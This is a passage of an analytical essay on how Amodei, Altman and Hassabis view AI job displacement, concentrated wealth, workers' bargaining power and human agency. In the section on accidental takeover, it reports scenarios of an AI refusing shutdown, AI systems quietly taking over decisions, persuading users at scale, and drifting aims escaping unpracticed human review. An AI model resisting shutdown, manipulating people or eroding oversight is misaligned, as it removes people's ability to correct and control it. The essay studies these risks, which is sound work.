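The last column of the table also holds GDP fixed, whereas Amodei imagines it growing by 10–20% a year. At that rate GDP would double in about four to seven years, and a fortune of $1.5 trillion would then equal 2.5% of it, only slightly more than Rockefeller's share. Amodei isn't opposed to large fortunes in general, since the hope of one can encourage innovation. But when the economy is growing this fast and single individuals hold "appreciable fractions of the GDP", he thinks there is less reason to worry about discouraging innovation and more reason to worry about a concentration of wealth that "will break society".

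American democracy survived Rockefeller's wealth, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of his company, Standard Oil. Amodei does not discuss the break-up, but his argument about leverage suggests one reason why public opposition could succeed. Industrialists then needed huge numbers of workers, who could strike and many of whom could vote. A fortune of the same relative size might be harder to restrain if its owner needed hardly any workers. The danger therefore depends more on workers' loss of leverage than on the dollar figures, though Amodei discusses leverage much more briefly.

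Amodei stands to benefit from the boom he describes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was boasting of a "$30 trillion total addressable market" as it prepared to go public. That figure is roughly the revenue available to a company that won every possible customer. It is not a forecast, and it measures something different from the $30 trillion valuation in the January essay. Still, the opportunity Anthropic was presenting to investors was much like what its chief executive had described as a danger to democracy.

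All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Someone with a fortune of $1.5 trillion who did the same would keep $300 billion and give $1.2 trillion to causes they had probably chosen themselves. The gift could save many lives, but it would also let one person decide how to spend a sum equal to 4% of GDP. Amodei seems aware of this, because he writes that those at the forefront of the boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power".

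### Companies and governments that need each other

Rich people can influence politics directly through donations, lobbying or media ownership, but Amodei is particularly concerned about the shared interests of technology companies and the US government. Spending on AI data centres already accounts for a substantial part of US economic growth, so the government has a political interest in keeping that spending high. Technology companies benefit from friendly treatment by the government. He sees the results in companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's support for "extreme anti-regulatory policies on AI".

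He adds in a footnote that this growth comes from investment in anticipation of future profits, and that AI's own productivity does not yet explain much of it. The political effect can therefore arrive before AI has replaced many workers. A government that depends on data-centre spending for growth has to satisfy the companies that build the data centres, which gives them the kind of leverage that his argument attributes to the population. He does not make this comparison, but it would help explain why he thinks the problem has already begun.

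His evidence is suggestive at best. Companies may avoid criticising a government for many reasons, and politicians may oppose regulation because they think it harmful. Anthropic's own history also counts somewhat against him. He says its valuation rose more than sixfold in a year even though it openly disagreed with the administration on regulation and export controls. By June, he described public worry about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should", and he thought it had made policymakers unusually open to acting. People evidently still had influence then, though they might lose it later.

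In February 2026, Amodei also complained about who runs the AI companies. On a podcast hosted by the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, he said there was "a certain randomness" to how a few people came to lead companies that might soon power much of the economy. In remarks reported by Angelo, he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with this concentration of power, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". He had said something similar to CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports his view that a small group of AI leaders, himself included, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

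The word "accident" fits an account in which power shifts without anyone plotting to take it. But the remark is about a few executives controlling an important technology, which could happen even in an economy that still needed everyone's work. In June Amodei added a historical comparison, writing that companies such as the East India Company had grown powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one. He says much more about power concentrating at the top than about ordinary people losing the means to resist it.

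### Harm through ordinary business

People could also lose control of their own lives while remaining prosperous and keeping all their legal rights. Amodei discusses this near the end of the January essay, in a section on "indirect effects" that he calls a catchall for "unknown unknowns". He writes that even if AI does not attack people and no state uses it to oppress them, a lot could go wrong through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions".

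Amodei asks whether AI might invent a religion and convert millions, or whether most people might become addicted in some way to talking with it. He also asks whether people could end up "puppeted" by AI systems that watch their every move and tell them exactly what to do and say. Their lives would be "good", but without freedom or "any pride of accomplishment".

This might happen without anyone intending it. Someone asks an AI how to answer a difficult email, then how to settle a quarrel, then whether to accept a job. Each time, the advice is better than their own judgement, so it is sensible to follow it. After some years they have made few decisions of their own and are out of practice at making them. The company earns more when people use its product more, and a rival whose assistant often told people to think for themselves might lose customers. Amodei's word "nominally" suggests that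 people who agree to each piece of advice may still not have chosen the life that results.

Amodei offers these scenarios as speculation and jokes that he could produce dozens with the creator of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology gone wrong. His "early hints" are concerns about delusions linked to AI use, AI driving people to suicide, and romantic relationships with AI. Most of these involve acute harm to some users, so they are weak evidence that most people would become comfortably dependent on AI. They do suggest that an ordinary commercial product can have a strong influence over someone.

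Amodei's main answer is to improve Claude's constitution, a document of about 75 pages that describes how the model should behave. Anthropic has Claude carry out many of its training tasks in line with the document, and a copy of Claude judges the results. Amodei wants models to serve their users' long-term interests in a way that "thoughtful people would endorse". This might well produce an assistant that encourages people to make their own decisions. But this protection of human agency would depend on a choice by the company that sells the assistant, and it would not affect assistants from less careful competitors.

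In February 2026, Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Amodei how people could stay in charge once they came to see AI as a peer, or even as their superior. According to StationLM's transcript of the interview, *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), Amodei said he was "dreaming" and imagined models that want the best for people and want to be listened to, but do not want to "take away your freedom and your agency". The models would in a way watch over people, who would keep their own will.

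Douthat thought the idea of machines watching over everyone, however benevolently, sounded dystopian. Amodei wondered in reply whether the good ending might be quite close to "some of the subtle bad endings". This is a significant concession, because a person who freely takes excellent advice and a person who cannot manage without it may behave the same way for years, and a satisfaction survey might not reveal the difference.

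### Purpose without economic value

In the May 2025 interview on CNN, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei about inequality and about what Cooper's young children could aspire to if machines did nearly everything better. Amodei said he would take the questions one by one, but he answered only the one about inequality before Cooper changed the subject. Elsewhere in his remarks to CNN, quoted in Maruf's *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*, Amodei said that if AI outperformed people at almost all intellectual tasks, "we're going to have to think about how to order our society".

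Cooper did not get an answer, but Amodei gives one in the January essay. He thinks finding purpose is "a matter of attitude". He says people don't have to be the best in the world at something to find it worthwhile, and they can spend very long periods on stories and projects they love. In his view, society needs to "break the link" between producing economic value and having self-worth and meaning. He uses the word "simply" to introduce this step, but then calls it a transition that society might not handle well.

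In a footnote to the June essay, Amodei points out that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountain climbing, and are still revered for it, although machines can do all three better. These examples show that an activity need not become pointless once a machine surpasses us at it. They are less helpful for thinking about a whole population, because few people win admiration as climbers or chess players, while ordinary jobs give millions of people a routine, colleagues and the knowledge that someone depends on them. Retirement may be a better comparison, since many retired people live full lives, although most of them have decades of work to look back on, which younger people would not.

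This hope is also in tension with the leverage argument. Amodei wants people to stop basing their self-worth on their economic value, but he also thinks democracy depends on their having economic value. A society could change its attitudes and still lose its political protection, because people's devotion to a pursuit such as chess gives a government no reason to listen to them. The society might even notice the loss later, since contented people have less reason to protest.

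### Agency as fulfilment or as influence

By June, Amodei was writing that any response to job displacement must provide for everyone economically and also meet people's need for "meaning, purpose, and agency", which he called "ultimately more important". He said society would have to work out how to meet that need, which was "not something policy can directly address". In his view, policy can give society more time to do this by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected.

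He does not define agency here, but he seems to mean mostly personal fulfilment. He lists it with meaning and purpose, then hopes that people can live "lives of deep purpose" and build beautiful things, a hope he illustrates in the footnote about chess and climbing. His other remarks fit this reading. A "puppeted" person lacks freedom in daily life and pride in their achievements, and the models he imagined for Douthat would leave people in control of their own lives. People could have all of this without any say over taxes, wars or the uses of AI.

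Some of what Amodei says also supports a political reading. He says that the need for meaning, purpose and agency depends on "deep questions about how society is organized", which include who makes its decisions. He asks society as a whole to find the answer, which assumes that ordinary people will still be able to take part. When discussing human control over AI in the Douthat interview, he listed it as a goal separate from giving people a good experience of AI.

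The personal reading is more convincing because it fits better with what he says about policy. No law can give someone a purpose, but policy can directly address influence over society, because laws decide who may vote, whether workers may organise and how citizens can challenge officials. Amodei knows this, since the same June essay proposes limits on the power of both states and companies. He usually discusses public influence in terms of leverage, concentrated power or civil liberties, and he seems to use "agency" mainly for how people live.

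Amodei wants policy to give society time to decide what people should live for. But if people lose their economic leverage during that time, the companies and officials who control the AI will have less reason to act on what people decide.

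## Altman on new jobs, labour's bargaining power and access to AI

In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), published four years before Amodei's interviews on the subject, Sam Altman argued that AI would make most things much cheaper while shifting wealth and power from labour to capital. He proposed taxing companies and land to give every citizen a share. A commentary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution* concluded that politics would decide whether such a world became "a post-scarcity utopia or a feudal dystopia". In 2025 and 2026 Altman still worried about this shift in power, but he relied more on giving everyone access to powerful AI as the remedy.

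### Capital and labour in February 2025

In *Three Observations*, Altman writes that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and that this "may require early intervention". He doesn't explain how this would happen, but an example earlier in the post suggests that employers who could use AI agents would have little to fear from a strike. He imagines a software agent that can do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days and with plenty of human supervision. He then imagines a million such agents, and similar ones in every field of knowledge work.

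He suggests protecting the balance either with a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, or by making AI as cheap as possible, which he thinks might often have the same effect. He estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of ten billion in ten years, which is slightly more than the number of people alive. This may be why he hopes that anyone in 2035 will be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025.

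Even if that came true, it might do little for workers' bargaining power, which depends on what they have compared with their employers. An employer who can afford a thousand times as much AI as a worker today could still afford a thousand times as much after both became ten billion times better off. Altman comes close to this point when he writes that technology does not seem to guarantee greater equality. He also expects land and luxury goods to become much more expensive, and cheap AI would not help people outbid richer buyers for land.

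Altman also wants wide access to AI because he thinks the likely alternative is that authoritarian governments use it to control their people through mass surveillance. He therefore favours giving individuals more control over the technology, including through more open-source models, although he accepts that this involves trade-offs with safety.

### Why he expects new jobs

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman predicted "whole classes of jobs going away". He expected the cost of AI to fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses, and expected robots to eventually mine, drive, run factories and build more robots. But he thought the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before, and that people would find "new things to do and new things to want", as they did after the industrial revolution.

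*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the economics newsletter fasterplease, contrasted this with Amodei's warning of 20% unemployment. It was sympathetic to Altman's view because important technologies have often taken a long time to raise productivity. This history is a good reason to expect a slower transition, but it does not answer Amodei's argument that AI could do the new jobs too.

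Altman's best answer to this is that people are "hard-wired to care about other people" and care little about machines. He gave an example in July 2025, when Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, interviewed him at a conference on bank regulation. He said ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world, but he did not want to trust it with his health unless a human doctor was involved (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference*, 2025). He did not feel this way about customer support, where he expected human jobs to be "totally, totally gone". He did not estimate how much work resembles medicine and how much resembles customer support.

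He also argued that the world has far too little labour. For example, an hour's wait to see a doctor means that there are too few doctors or that they get too little done. He said programmers had become ten times as productive, but the world might want a hundred or even a thousand times as much software. A hundredfold increase would require ten times as many programmers.

Other figures he gave in the same conversation are less reassuring. He said AI had helped him finish a programming task in five minutes that would have taken an expensive programmer 20 to 40 hours, a speedup of 240 to 480 times. If all programming sped up that much and demand rose a hundredfold, the world would need fewer than half as many programmers as before. He also imagined that an application that once cost $100,000 might cost ten cents by 2030. At a millionth of the price, even a thousandfold increase in demand would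 cut total spending on software to a thousandth, and programmers cannot earn more than their customers spend. These were rough illustrations from a live interview, so the exact numbers matter little, but demand for software could grow more slowly than productivity, as demand for food did.

Altman is cheerful about how strange the new jobs may be. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many people today have fake jobs and are just playing games. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look "very fake" to us and feel important to the people doing them. In July 2026, he said that even AI would never lead to a shorter working week (Tangermann, 2026). He predicted that after superintelligence people will be "much busier" than they expected, and that they will complain about it but secretly be happy.

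This answers the question about purpose better than Amodei does, because people would still have jobs, but it does much less for their economic leverage. The medieval farmer would be wrong about many of today's office jobs, since accountants, dispatchers and programmers help to get food into shops, and people would soon notice if they all stopped work. If robots ran the whole supply chain, as Altman expects, a strike by people in the new jobs might disappoint their customers without threatening anyone's food or electricity. A government could then have little need for its workers even if everyone had a job.

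### Solving alignment, then spreading superintelligence

At the end of *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggests a plan in two steps. Developers should first solve the alignment problem, which he defines as being able to guarantee that AI systems act towards what people "collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. The industry should then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He expects society to make mistakes but trusts it to learn from them and adapt.

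By this definition, an assistant that made people comfortably dependent on it would be misaligned if they did not want that in the long run. The plan could therefore prevent some of the harm that Amodei fears from ordinary business. But developers would have to build in what people collectively want before most people have access to superintelligence. Altman wants the world to start discussing "collective alignment" and the broad limits on how people may use AI, but he doesn't say who would settle disagreements or how people could overrule a company that misjudged what they collectively want.

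In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi thanked Altman for sharing his views but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when thezvi thought that by default it clearly would not be. This is a reasonable complaint about the tone. Altman does mention "serious challenges", but all the plan's benefits depend on solving alignment first, and he gives no reason in the post to think that developers will do so.

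### How AI might "accidentally" take over

Altman came closest to describing structural disempowerment a month later, at the Federal Reserve conference. Rob Blackwell of IntraFi, a company that serves banks, asked what kept him up at night. Altman began with two familiar dangers: an enemy might get superintelligence first and use it to design a bioweapon or bring down the power grid, or an AI system might refuse to let people turn it off. He then described a third, which he found harder to imagine but "quite scary", in which AI models "kind of accidentally take over the world".

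In this scenario, the models become so much smarter than people, and so embedded in society, that people have to rely on them without really understanding what they are doing. The models never rebel, but Altman said that society could still "veer in a sort of strange direction", even "without a drop of malevolence from anyone".

He illustrated this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people found that a human and a computer together played better than either did alone. The computer might suggest ten moves and the human would choose the best. Then the programs became so good that human partners, who no longer understood what was going on, only made them play worse. Altman recalled the partnership as lasting two or three months, but two amateurs using computers won an open tournament against grandmasters in 2005, so it lasted years. The longer period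 gives some hope that people will be useful partners to AI for a while, though chess programs did eventually play better without them.

Young people had told Altman that they could not make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything and would do whatever it said. He saw this as an early sign of the danger, called it "a really common thing" and said OpenAI was studying it. He thought it would be bad even if the advice were far better than a human therapist's, because there was something dangerous about people collectively deciding to live as AI told them to.

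Altman's long-term example was a US president who could not do better than follow the recommendations of "ChatGPT-7", without really understanding them. He said he might also become unable to improve on the system's decisions about OpenAI, and hand the company over to it. Each such choice "might be the right decision in any individual case", he said, but together they would transfer much of society's decision-making to a system that keeps changing in ways people don't fully understand.

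Removing human review can reduce mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes two mistakes in every hundred decisions. A human reviewer catches one of them but also overrules three good decisions out of misunderstanding. The reviewer raises the total from two mistakes to four, so a sensible organisation stops using the reviewer. This works well as long as the organisation can recognise mistakes. If the system's aims slowly drifted from what people wanted, the drift might not appear in the count, and nobody would still have the practice to notice it.

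This is very close to structural disempowerment, but Altman's explanation differs from Kulveit and colleagues' and from Amodei's argument about leverage. In Altman's scenario, people lose control because they can no longer follow the reasoning behind decisions, whether or not anyone still needs their work. Earlier in the conversation, he had predicted plenty of new jobs. If he is right about both, a society could have full employment and still lose control of its direction.

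Altman did not mention that "ChatGPT-7" would presumably belong to OpenAI. A president who always followed the model's advice would depend on the company that trained it and could change it, even if that company did not want to govern. Accidentally handing power to AI could therefore also concentrate power in a few companies.

Altman returned to the subject in October 2025, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he said accidental takeover was much scarier than the dangers most people discuss, and this time he stressed persuasion. If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen said that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade. Altman replied, "I hope you're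 right." Cowen's experience is only partly reassuring, because a professor usually argues with students for a term, while an assistant may advise someone every day for decades.

In the same interview, Altman said he wanted OpenAI to be "the first big company run by an AI CEO". Cowen suggested that AI might run parts of it, and Altman answered that he meant "the whole thing". He asked what was standing in the way and how OpenAI could speed it up, and he called the change good for society. Three months earlier, he had listed handing OpenAI to an AI system among his examples of how things could go wrong. The two views do not strictly contradict each other, since a human board could dismiss an AI chief executive and OpenAI would be choosing only for itself. But if the AI ran OpenAI better than Altman did, competitors would have to respond, and a series of reasonable individual choices could produce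 the collective result he feared.

### "Outwork a GPU"

By March 2026 Altman expected people to become dependent on AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reports his remarks at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock. Altman predicted that the thinking capacity inside data centres might exceed human capacity outside them by late 2028. He also predicted that chief executives, presidents and leading scientists would eventually be unable to do their jobs without relying heavily on AI.

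At the same event, Altman returned to the subject of labour and capital. He said capitalism has depended on some balance of power between the two, and that this changes if it is "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU", the type of chip that runs most AI. He said that if there were an easy answer that everyone agreed on, "we'd have done it by now", and that he didn't think anyone knew what to do.

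This is the closest Altman comes to Amodei's argument about economic leverage, but Amodei applies it to democracy and Altman discusses only how capitalism works. Altman also refers only to "current" jobs. People might regain some bargaining power if they move into new work that machines cannot do or that customers want a person to do.

That may be why he could also say, in December 2025, that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer". He expects people to invent new roles eventually, after a "painful adjustment" over the next few years. But he gives no reason to think that the new roles would restore labour's bargaining power, and some new companies might have no workers for their owners to bargain with. He said at the summit that entrepreneurs in India were already trying to build "zero person" start-ups, which use AI for software, legal work and customer support.

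Futurism's *Honest Man* accused Altman of acknowledging painful truths that he had no plan to act on. This was a fair criticism of his speech, which offered little beyond very cheap AI for everyone, but OpenAI published proposals the next month in its "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Altman also complained that almost every company laying people off now blamed AI, whether or not it was the cause.

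### Does access to AI give people bargaining power?

In *Our principles*, a signed statement from April, Altman (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, a few companies use and control superintelligence and hold the power. In the other, people hold power "in a decentralized way". He strongly prefers the second, so OpenAI aims to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He cites a belief in shared prosperity to explain why the company buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is still relatively small.

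A mixture of the two futures seems at least as likely. Billions of people could use AI every day while a few companies own the models and data centres. Whether those users had any power would depend on what their access to AI allowed them to refuse.

A bookkeeper might be worth $50 an hour to her employer and able to earn $20 an hour working for herself. Her wage will be between the two because she would leave if paid less than $20 and her employer would not pay more than $50. The invented figures below illustrate how AI could change her bargaining position.

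| Situation | What she could earn alone, per hour | Most the employer would pay, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 | $50 |
| AI helps her run her own business | $35 | $50 |
| AI can also do her job for the employer | $35 | $10 |
| Her own clients use AI instead of her | $8 | $10 |

In the second row, access improves her position because she can now turn down any wage below $35. In the third, she loses the job but still earns a decent living from her own clients. In the fourth, everyone has the same AI, so nobody needs to pay her much for using it. Wide access therefore helps people who can add something customers want and cannot get from AI themselves, such as trust, taste or local knowledge, but it gives little bargaining power to someone whose only advantage was a skill that AI has made common.

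Altman's favourite story about ChatGPT fits the second row. At the Federal Reserve conference he described an Uber driver who used ChatGPT to handle contracts, customer emails and marketing for his struggling small business. The driver could not afford to hire people for this work, so his use of ChatGPT replaced no one, and Altman thought the business would otherwise have failed. AI gave the driver some independence, although his competitors could soon use it in the same way.

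The provider could also take much of the benefit. With AI, the bookkeeper can earn $15 an hour more working alone, but if only one company offered it, that company could charge her nearly all of the $15. It could also change the terms. Altman told Cowen that OpenAI had heavily restricted ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, to protect teenagers and people with mental health problems, and would soon relax the rules for adults. These may have been good decisions, but OpenAI made them for hundreds of millions of users, who could only complain or leave.

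Control of computing capacity may matter even more. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report of a July 2026 interview, says OpenAI closed its video generator Sora because coding agents were a more important use of its resources. Another Chinese report, *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (虎嗅网, 2026), says OpenAI spent about $10 million on computing for a single mathematical proof. A subscriber paying $20 a month would need more than 41,000 years to spend that much. The subscriber has access to AI but can't decide, as OpenAI can, to use it on a problem at that scale.

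The best reply is that providers have to compete for customers. Altman dislikes charging by the token, the small unit of text that AI models process, and OpenAI wanted to charge a single price for each finished task instead. 虎嗅网 reports that customers strongly objected. They preferred to pay by the token, even if it cost more, because they did not want prices they could not check. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* describes another interview, in which Altman said he always assumed good, cheap models would exist elsewhere and that OpenAI could live on modest profit margins. If the bookkeeper can easily switch to one of those models, no provider can take her whole $15.

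Electricity supports the same argument. Households do not control power stations, but cheap electric motors let small workshops use machines that once needed a factory's steam engine. Access to AI could likewise help citizens understand a law, check an official's figures or organise a campaign, giving them influence that does not depend on anyone needing their labour.

This is a good reply on price but a weaker one on power. Customers influence a company because they pay it. If most people lost their wages, AI providers would try hardest to please companies and governments. The customers who defeated OpenAI's pricing plan were probably businesses too. Governments in many countries made electricity suppliers serve everyone and limited what they could charge, but that required citizens who could get laws passed. Altman often compares AI to a utility, but *Our principles* does not propose similar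 rights for users.

Altman accepts that access to AI is not enough. He writes that democratic processes must also shape the key decisions about AI, and that AI labs should not make them alone. Access by itself cannot guarantee public control, which is the more important safeguard because it could also protect access. He also says OpenAI may sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". That is sensible if a model could help someone make a new pathogen, but people cannot rely on AI as a source of power if a company may restrict their access whenever it judges the danger too great.

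The compute budget Altman suggested in 2025 might give people a stronger bargaining position if it were a legal right to a share of computing capacity that they could use, lend or withhold, because companies would then need something from ordinary people again. Altman did not develop the idea this way, and much would depend on whether governments enforced the right against the companies that owned the machines.

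### From wider access to limits on AI

Altman's forecasts about jobs became milder during 2026. In May, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*, he said that a general collapse in employment was unlikely, though customer support and some other kinds of work would largely disappear. In an August interview with the podcaster David Senra, he admitted that he had misjudged how fast change would come. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software industry quickly when it came out in 2023, but people went on buying from the same companies and working in familiar ways. He was rather glad of this inertia because it would make the transition smoother, though he still thought the transition would be huge.

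Altman was also increasingly worried about control. Another account of the August interview, 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), reports that his two main fears were that people might lose control of very capable AI and that, to prevent this, they might concentrate power in a few companies, models or individuals. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* takes its title from his answer. In July he had called the struggle between AI authoritarianism and freedom the central one of the age and said that trading freedom for safety was always a loss in the long run. That second claim is hard to reconcile with his April statement that OpenAI might sometimes have to make such a trade.

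In October Altman was still willing to accept considerable risk. *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Later that month, in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he criticised the AI industry for failing to explain why the risks were worth taking. He imagined an ordinary person hearing that AI may cure cancer and make things cheaper, but also that they will have no job and "no ability to have control, or choice, or freedom" over their future. He presented this as a caricature of what people feel and did not say that they were right.

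He also said in that interview that he would rather have a trillion AIs slightly above human ability than one supreme AI. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs". Wide access would mean very little if that happened, since people would have no other provider.

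Altman's position changed most clearly in a podcast released on 6 December. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports that he now wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people could still understand it and predict what would happen. He was not very confident that AI could safely begin to improve itself without human help, and he thought there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" this could go. He said such limits seemed more important than a rule giving everyone access to new models before AI companies used them for automated research. He found this conclusion hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but he cared more about people staying in control.

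Altman still supports wide access, since the rule he ranked lower concerns only who gets new models first, but he no longer treats access as the main protection. The limit he proposes fits the danger he described in July 2025, because a president who could still follow ChatGPT's reasoning could reject bad advice. But some authority would have to be strong enough to enforce the limit on every developer, and that could create the concentration of power he warned against in August.

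It would do much less to restore the balance between labour and capital. A trillion AIs would be more than a hundred for every person alive, and even if each were only slightly more capable than a human, few people could outwork them.

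## Hassabis on abundance, distribution and meaning

Demis Hassabis has written much less than Amodei or Altman about what people will do once AI can outwork them, and has given most of his views on the subject in interviews. He won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He now chairs the laboratory and is chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

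His earlier signed articles were mainly about science. In *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (2024), he and the Google executive James Manyika predicted a "golden age of discovery" and trusted human ingenuity to overcome AI's technical and ethical problems, given enough time and care.

### The essay of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis posted an essay titled *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on X and LinkedIn. It is mostly about governance. Seven of its sixteen paragraphs set out a plan for a US standards body that would test the most advanced AI models, and several others cover security risks and the race between companies and countries.

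Hassabis devotes one paragraph of fewer than 90 words to the economy and the purpose of life. He asks what new economic models would help everyone thrive in a "post-scarcity world", what values people will want to live by, what meaning and purpose will be, and how "even the human condition itself" might change. He answers none of these questions, but says that technologists should not settle them alone and that every part of society has to help. The blogger Manton Reece quoted this paragraph when he linked to the essay, although it is the least developed part.

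The first question assumes that scarcity will end. Hassabis is more careful earlier in the essay, where he writes that "we could even reach a point" at which resources no longer limit human progress. He also says the economic questions will remain "even if we solve" the technical problems, but the essay never mentions jobs, wages or unemployment. His interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), published the same day, was also about regulation and risk. An essay proposing a testing regime doesn't need a theory of work, but readers have to piece together his views on work from his conversations.

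### How science could make goods plentiful

In June 2025 Hassabis told WIRED that AGI could bring "radical abundance", a future in which AI-driven science makes most goods plentiful. He expects this to come from solving "root-node" scientific problems, whose solutions make many other advances possible. His examples in the December 2025 Google DeepMind podcast *The future of intelligence* include better batteries, nuclear fusion and superconductors.

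AlphaFold is Hassabis's main evidence that AI can solve such problems. Biologists could once spend years working out the structure of a single protein. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, and over 3 million researchers use it, according to *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a Google spin-off that tries to find drugs by computer simulation instead of slow laboratory work. He believes this could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient.

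Cheap energy would affect even more of the economy, because people need energy to make and move almost everything. Hassabis gave WIRED the example of fresh water. Desalination plants can make it from seawater, but they use a lot of energy. If fusion made energy clean and almost free, a dry country could produce its own water and would have less reason to quarrel with its neighbours over a shared river. He hopes people would then stop seeing the world as a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what another loses.

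At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis acknowledged one limit on how fast this could happen. AI can quickly check whether code or mathematics is right, he said, but researchers may have to test a new chemical compound by experiment. A drug designed in an afternoon would still need trials in patients, and a fusion plant with a perfect blueprint would still have to be built. He has been less cautious about dates elsewhere, claiming that AGI would allow people to start colonizing the galaxy in 2030. Wilkins (2025) responded sceptically to that claim in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*.

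Cheaper energy also reduces only the part of a product's price that pays for energy. If energy makes up 40% of the cost of desalinated water, free energy would cut that cost by 40%, and customers would still have to pay for the pumps, filters and pipes. Radical abundance therefore requires AI and robots to make nearly everything else cheap too, including the work that people now do, so the abundance Hassabis hopes for would probably come with the job displacement that Amodei fears.

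### Who would own the abundance?

WIRED's interviewer, Steven Levy, objected that rich countries already have abundance but do not share it fairly. Hassabis agreed that people had been bad at cooperating, but hoped that radical abundance would make them less selfish.

This is his best answer to the objection, and a simple example strengthens it. Suppose the owners of an economy's machines earn 100 between them, and everyone else needs 100 to live well. If the owners' income never grows, paying for everyone else would take all of it. If it grows to 1,000, they could pay the same 100 and still have nine times their original income. Growth therefore makes redistribution much easier to afford and resistance to it harder to justify.

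But the owners would still have to agree to pay, or someone would have to make them. Amodei's leverage argument is that people whose work nobody needs may have no way to force them. Hassabis's projects show that the same science can lead to different kinds of ownership. Google DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions, which helps explain why millions of researchers use them. Isomorphic Labs is a business and will presumably sell its drugs. A patented drug can cost little to make and still be too expensive for many patients.

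Some goods also stay scarce however productive machines become. Suppose a house costs $400,000, half for the building and half for the land. If robots cut the cost of the building to $2,000, a hundredth of what it was, the buyer still pays $202,000. Land now accounts for 99% of the price, and it may become more expensive, because people who save money on everything else can bid more for a good location. Most of the benefit could go to whoever already owns the land.

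Hassabis expects people to explore the galaxy eventually, which would provide more room, but not where most people now want to live. Status is even harder to expand, because a society cannot put everyone in the top tenth. Political influence is similarly limited, because if a small group gains more say over a country's laws, everyone else has less, even if they are all ten times richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this combination of greater wealth and less influence relative disempowerment, and radical abundance does not by itself prevent it.

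At Davos, Hassabis said there might be ways to share the new wealth more fairly, but "I don't know if we have the right institutions to do that", according to the transcript published by the World Economic Forum. He also said he was "constantly surprised" that more professional economists were not thinking about what would happen after AGI.

### Jobs before AGI and after it

Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired a conversation between Hassabis and Amodei and asked Hassabis whether new jobs would replace those lost to AI, as economists have usually argued. He said they would in the near term, and that the new jobs might be more valuable and perhaps more meaningful. He expected AI to begin affecting junior jobs and internships during 2026, and thought something like a slowdown in hiring was already noticeable at Google DeepMind. This was his impression, and he gave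 no figures.

Hassabis told students to become "unbelievably proficient" with AI tools, which are nearly free and available to almost everyone. He thought this might prepare them for a profession better than a traditional internship would. The advice is sensible for any one student, but an internship also introduces the student to an employer. If employers have the same tools and need fewer junior staff, a generation of proficient graduates could still be competing for fewer jobs.

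Hassabis limited this optimism to roughly the next five years. Once AGI arrived, he said, "we would be in uncharted territory". Amodei thought he and Hassabis might disagree only about timing. He expected that within one to five years AI would overwhelm the labour market's ability to adapt, whereas Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away. Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline, and both would have liked more time.

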